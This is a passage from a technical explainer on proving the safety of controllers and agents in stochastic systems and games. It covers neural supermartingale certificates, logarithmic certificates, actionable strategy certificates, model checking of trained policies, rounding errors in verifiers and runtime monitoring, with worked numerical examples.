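The balancing pole from the previous section shows why the constants matter. Suppose the wind is now random, with every d from −1 to 1 equally likely, and the motor pushes with u = −1.5x. The next lean is 0.5x + d, so a pole within 2 degrees of upright stays within that range. To prove that it gets within 1 degree, take V(x) = |x|. At a lean of 1 degree, the expected next value of V is 0.625, a decrease of 0.375, and the decrease is greater at larger leans up to 2 degrees.

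The constants are L_V = 1, L_f = 2 and L_π = 1.5, so K = 6 and τ can be at most about 0.06. Covering leans from 1 to 2 degrees on both sides takes 16 grid points. Four would be enough for the true sensitivity, which is at most 1.5, but K is larger because it does not account for the motor cancelling most of the lean's growth. The 12 extra points are trivial here, but in six dimensions a grid four times finer has 4,096 times as many points.

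Žikelić's team tested the method on three simulated tasks with a limit of three hours. They compared it with an earlier method that proves only that the policy reaches the target, and they extracted a safety bound from that earlier method's certificate.

| Task | Highest probability proved, earlier method | Highest probability proved, reach-avoid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
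| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | None | 90.4% |

A second experiment started from poorly trained policies. With the policy fixed, the learner found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it proved 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The loop can therefore repair a policy as well as check it, if the policy isn't too bad to begin with.

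### Probabilities close to 1

A failure rate of 10 per cent is far too high for most safety-critical uses, and proving a higher probability of safety requires a much steeper certificate. For p = 0.999999, V has to rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least a million in the unsafe ones. If the two sets are one unit apart, V's Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999, so the grid has to be extremely fine.

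Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. It then has to rise only from 0 to about 13.8. The fourth condition becomes

log E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(x) − ε

This is stricter than requiring the average of V to fall, because it gives extra weight to outcomes where V is high. But the much smaller range more than compensates. In one example, with p = 0.9999, the new check permits a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension, which means over 200,000 times fewer points in three dimensions.

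Badings and his co-workers also use a tighter bound for K. The usual bound for a network multiplies the constants of its layers, as if the worst case occurred in every layer at once. Their method tracks how strongly each neuron affects the output. Together with a second improvement, this lowers the bound for a small example network from 10 to 4. Their verifier refines the grid only where a finer grid might help. If a grid point itself breaks a condition, refinement cannot help, and the learner has to change the networks. With these improvements, they verified policies with thresholds as high as 99.9999 per cent.

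All these methods assume that the developer knows how likely each disturbance is. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) assumes only a known range of disturbances and a set of independent samples. It proves that a system has some chance of staying safe forever from at least one state if and only if the safe set contains a region that no disturbance in the range can push it out of. For the pole, leans of up to 2 degrees form such a region. If gusts could reach 2 in either direction instead of 1, no such region would exist. The pole would then eventually fall with probability 1 under any continuous controller, however rare the strongest gusts were.

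The method first computes the region without using any probabilities. It then uses the samples to bound the chance that the system reaches the region safely within a fixed number of steps. This gives a PAC guarantee of safety for an unlimited time.

### When the inequality must hold for every opponent

The work on neural certificates described so far has one player, so a fixed policy leaves only one expected next value to check at each state. In a turn-based game, a state where the opponent moves needs one inequality for each of the opponent's actions, as in the corridor. The proof stays the same, but the verifier has to search the opponent's actions as well as the states for violations. Each robot in the touchdown game has 12 joint commands, so a grid with only 10 values for each of the opponent's commands would have a trillion combinations to check at every state.

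In a concurrent game, the inequality includes the agent's action probabilities and must hold separately for each of the opponent's actions, as in the budget rule for shields. Suppose the agent runs with probability 0.01 in each round of the hide-or-run game. Then a valid certificate is c = 0.01 while the opponent still has the snowball, c = 1 after a hit, and c = 0 once the agent is home or the opponent has thrown and missed.

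A certificate built from training data can reveal that training covered too few opponents. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn the value function of a single-player policy into a certificate. If the agent gets a reward of 1 on every step in the target and 0 elsewhere, its discounted value V is at most 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The shortfall W = 1/(1 − γ) − V falls on average as the agent approaches the target, if the policy reaches the target with probability 1 and in bounded expected time.

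In the corridor with γ = 0.9, playing always-short against an opponent who always waits gives a shortfall W of about 2.81 at s, 2.01 at a, 0 at G and 10 at X. From a, the expected value of W at the next state is 1.12 if the opponent plays "wait", so W is a valid certificate against that opponent. If the opponent plays "block", the expected value is 3.41, which is above 2.01, so the check that covers all opponents fails.

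Abate and colleagues extend this to every requirement in linear temporal logic. For each of eight requirements on a slippery 20-by-20 grid, they tested one policy that met the requirement with probability 1 and one that did not. The certificates passed for all eight good policies and failed for the eight bad ones, and the model checker PRISM gave the same results. The tests used exact values for every state. A neural network only approximates these values, so its certificate would still need a verifier.

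### Actionable Strategy Certificates

According to Baier and colleagues, researchers had previously studied certificates like the corridor's only for Markov chains and problems with a single decision-maker. Their Actionable Strategy Certificates, published in September 2026, cover turn-based stochastic games with parity conditions, such as having to keep returning to a charger.

The guarantee has two parts. The agent must stay in some region with probability at least λ, and as long as it stays there, it must meet the requirement with probability 1. Except on a set of plays with probability zero, the agent can then fail only by leaving the region, so it succeeds with probability at least λ.

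The first part uses the same inequalities as the corridor. The function c is 1 outside the region and at most 1 − λ at the start. Inside the region, the expected value of c must not rise under the agent's chosen probabilities, whatever action the opponent takes. This condition makes the certificate "actionable", because the agent can use it during play to decide which mixes of actions are acceptable.

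Suppose the corridor agent has to avoid X with probability at least λ = 0.75, and take c(s) = 0.25 and c(a) = 0.325. Both of the opponent's inequalities hold at a. If the agent goes short with probability q and long otherwise, its own condition is

0.1(1 − q) + 0.325q ≤ 0.25

which allows any q up to 2/3. The agent can choose a different q on each visit, for any reason, without recalculating anything else. If it always uses 2/3 and the opponent always blocks, it crashes with probability exactly 0.25.

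The certificate leaves out some safe strategies. An agent that goes short once and then always long also crashes with probability at most 0.25, and the budget shield allowed this. But going short with certainty requires c(s) to be at least c(a), which is possible only if c(s) is 0.4 or more. The certificate has only one number per state, so it can't record whether the agent has already used up its risk. Baier and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of simplicity, and prove that every safe memoryless strategy has a certificate that permits it.

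The second part of the guarantee comes from a strategy template, which can contain three kinds of instruction:

- Never take this action.
- Take this action only finitely often.
- If the play keeps returning to these states, keep taking actions from this group.

The third kind prevents an agent from satisfying c by doing nothing. If the corridor agent can "stay" at s, the template requires it to keep trying to leave. The probabilities of leaving must add up to infinity if the agent stays at s forever, and a fixed minimum probability of leaving at every step ensures this. Probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to only 1/2, so an agent that used them would have a more than one-half chance of staying forever.

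The software starts from a single strategy that already meets the threshold. The region consists of the states from which this strategy has some chance of success against every opponent. Linear programming then finds values of c that leave the agent as much freedom as possible, and another tool computes the template. These steps took from about a second to just over a minute on six types of game with 257 to 34,645 states. For parity conditions, the times exclude finding the first strategy, which came from reinforcement learning with Mungojerrie.

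In the case study, a robot has to cross a grid without getting stuck in a puddle. Once across, it has to keep maintaining a machine if a human keeps using it, and recharge after each maintenance. Each action also causes a random amount of mechanical wear, which the robot can measure only when it chooses. The starting strategy guaranteed success with probability about 0.86. By picking the least damaging mix of actions that the certificate allowed, the robot reduced total wear by 40 per cent while keeping the same guarantee. Certificates with lower thresholds reduced wear further.

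These savings are averages over 2,000 simulated runs in which the human moved at random. They could be larger or smaller if the human moved differently, but the guarantee of 0.86 would still hold, because the theorem covers every strategy the human could follow in the model.

### Checking a trained policy without a certificate

If the developer has a finite model, a model checker can calculate what a trained policy achieves. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) does this for games in which every player is a trained neural network. At each state, starting from the initial one, the program gets an action from the network of the player whose turn it is and adds only the states to which that action can lead. The result is a Markov chain, which has random transitions but no choices, so a standard tool can compute the probability of any event in it.

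This makes some large games manageable. In the endgame of a simplified Pokémon battle, an ordinary model of all possible actions ran out of memory at about 31.5 million states. With both policies fixed, only 6,720 states remained, and the calculation took under seven minutes. A full battle was still too large to analyze within 24 hours. In a game where three agents collect coins, the trained agents had a calculated collision probability of 0.36.

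The answer is exact, but only for those particular opponents. In the corridor, this method would give always-short a crash probability of 0 if the other network had learned to wait. A worst-case result requires leaving the opponent's choices open, as in the exploitability calculation, so the model must include every state the opponent could reach.

Gross also replaces each randomised policy with one that always takes its most likely action. This can change the result completely. In the hide-or-run game, an agent that runs with probability 0.01 would become one that hides forever.

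Other tools examine the network alone. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues describe a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The developer specifies a range of sensor readings that describe this situation, and the verifier has to prove that no reading in the range makes "forward" the network's preferred action. An exact search either finds such a reading or proves that none exists. The problem is NP-hard, and the search time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

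Bound propagation is faster but can be inconclusive. Suppose the network scores turning above going forward by a margin of 0.3 + h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ both equal one sensor reading between 0 and 1, so the true margin is always 0.3. Bound propagation treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated, so it can show only that the margin is between −0.7 and 1.3. If the verifier splits the range of the reading into four equal parts, the lower limit in each part is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05, which proves that turning always scores higher. But splitting each of ten readings into four parts would produce about a million cases.

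Even a complete proof of this kind checks only individual steps. A verifier could prove that the pole's motor always pushes back with full force at a lean of 3 degrees, but the wind can still knock the pole over from there. A policy also determines which states it meets next, as Marzari's survey points out, so errors that are harmless on their own can accumulate.

A certificate also consists of one-step checks, but each one compares the present state with the next. Unlike the pole's one-step check, the condition on c prevents the system from moving to a worse state, at least on average. This is why many separate checks together give a guarantee about the whole play.

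### Errors in the checker

Mistakes in the learner can't make a guarantee false, because the verifier rejects any bad certificate. But the guarantee does depend on the verifier, the theorem behind it and the model all being correct. For the corridor, a few lines of code can check c. For a neural certificate, the verifier also has to compute Lipschitz constants and propagate bounds correctly, and it relies on a user-supplied constant for the system's dynamics.

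Baier and colleagues may have encountered an error of this kind. In some games, Mungojerrie's model checker gave results inconsistent with those of its learning algorithm. The researchers don't say which was wrong, and a user can't easily tell without a separate certificate.

Rounding is a more subtle source of error. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so a program may reject a correct certificate when the two sides of an inequality are exactly equal, as they are for "long" and "block". The program can ignore violations smaller than some tolerance, but then it may accept a false certificate. Suppose the tolerance is one in a million, and the agent repeats an action that crashes with probability one in ten million and otherwise leaves it at s. With c(s) = 0, the expected next value is one ten-millionth, so the program accepts a proof of perfect safety. But if the agent repeats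 the action forever, it crashes with probability 1. Over T steps, a tolerance of δ can add up to Tδ to the crash probability. At the tolerance above, this is negligible for 1,000 steps, but the bound grows without limit in an infinite play.

In finite games, a verifier can avoid rounding errors by using exact fractions. For neural networks, it can round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so that rounding makes the check stricter. It also has to account for rounding in the controller, because the network running on a robot doesn't compute exactly the same function as the network in the proof.

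The theorem behind a certificate can also be wrong, in which case even a perfect checker will confirm false guarantees. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan whose title states that the almost-sure safety guarantees of one type of stochastic barrier function "do not hold".

A proof assistant such as Lean can reduce how much users have to trust, because it accepts a proof only if a small program, the kernel, confirms every logical step. For the corridor, the proof would consist of three comparisons between fractions and an induction over the number of steps. For a neural certificate with millions of grid points, proving once that the verifier's code is correct and then running that code would be more practical. Users would still have to trust the kernel and the tools that run the code, and check that the formal statement expresses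 the property they want.

A proof about the model can't show that the model matches reality. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) addresses this with a monitor that tests, while the system is in use, whether the certificate's value still changes as it should on average. The monitor raises an alarm once it has enough statistical evidence of a violation. In the corridor, a betting test like the one used for confidence sequences could double a stake after each crash on the long route and multiply it by 8/9 after each success. If the true crash probability were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the stake would reach 20 times its starting value after roughly 67 runs, about 13 of them crashes. The monitor can't detect an error in the predicted effects of "block" until an opponent blocks.
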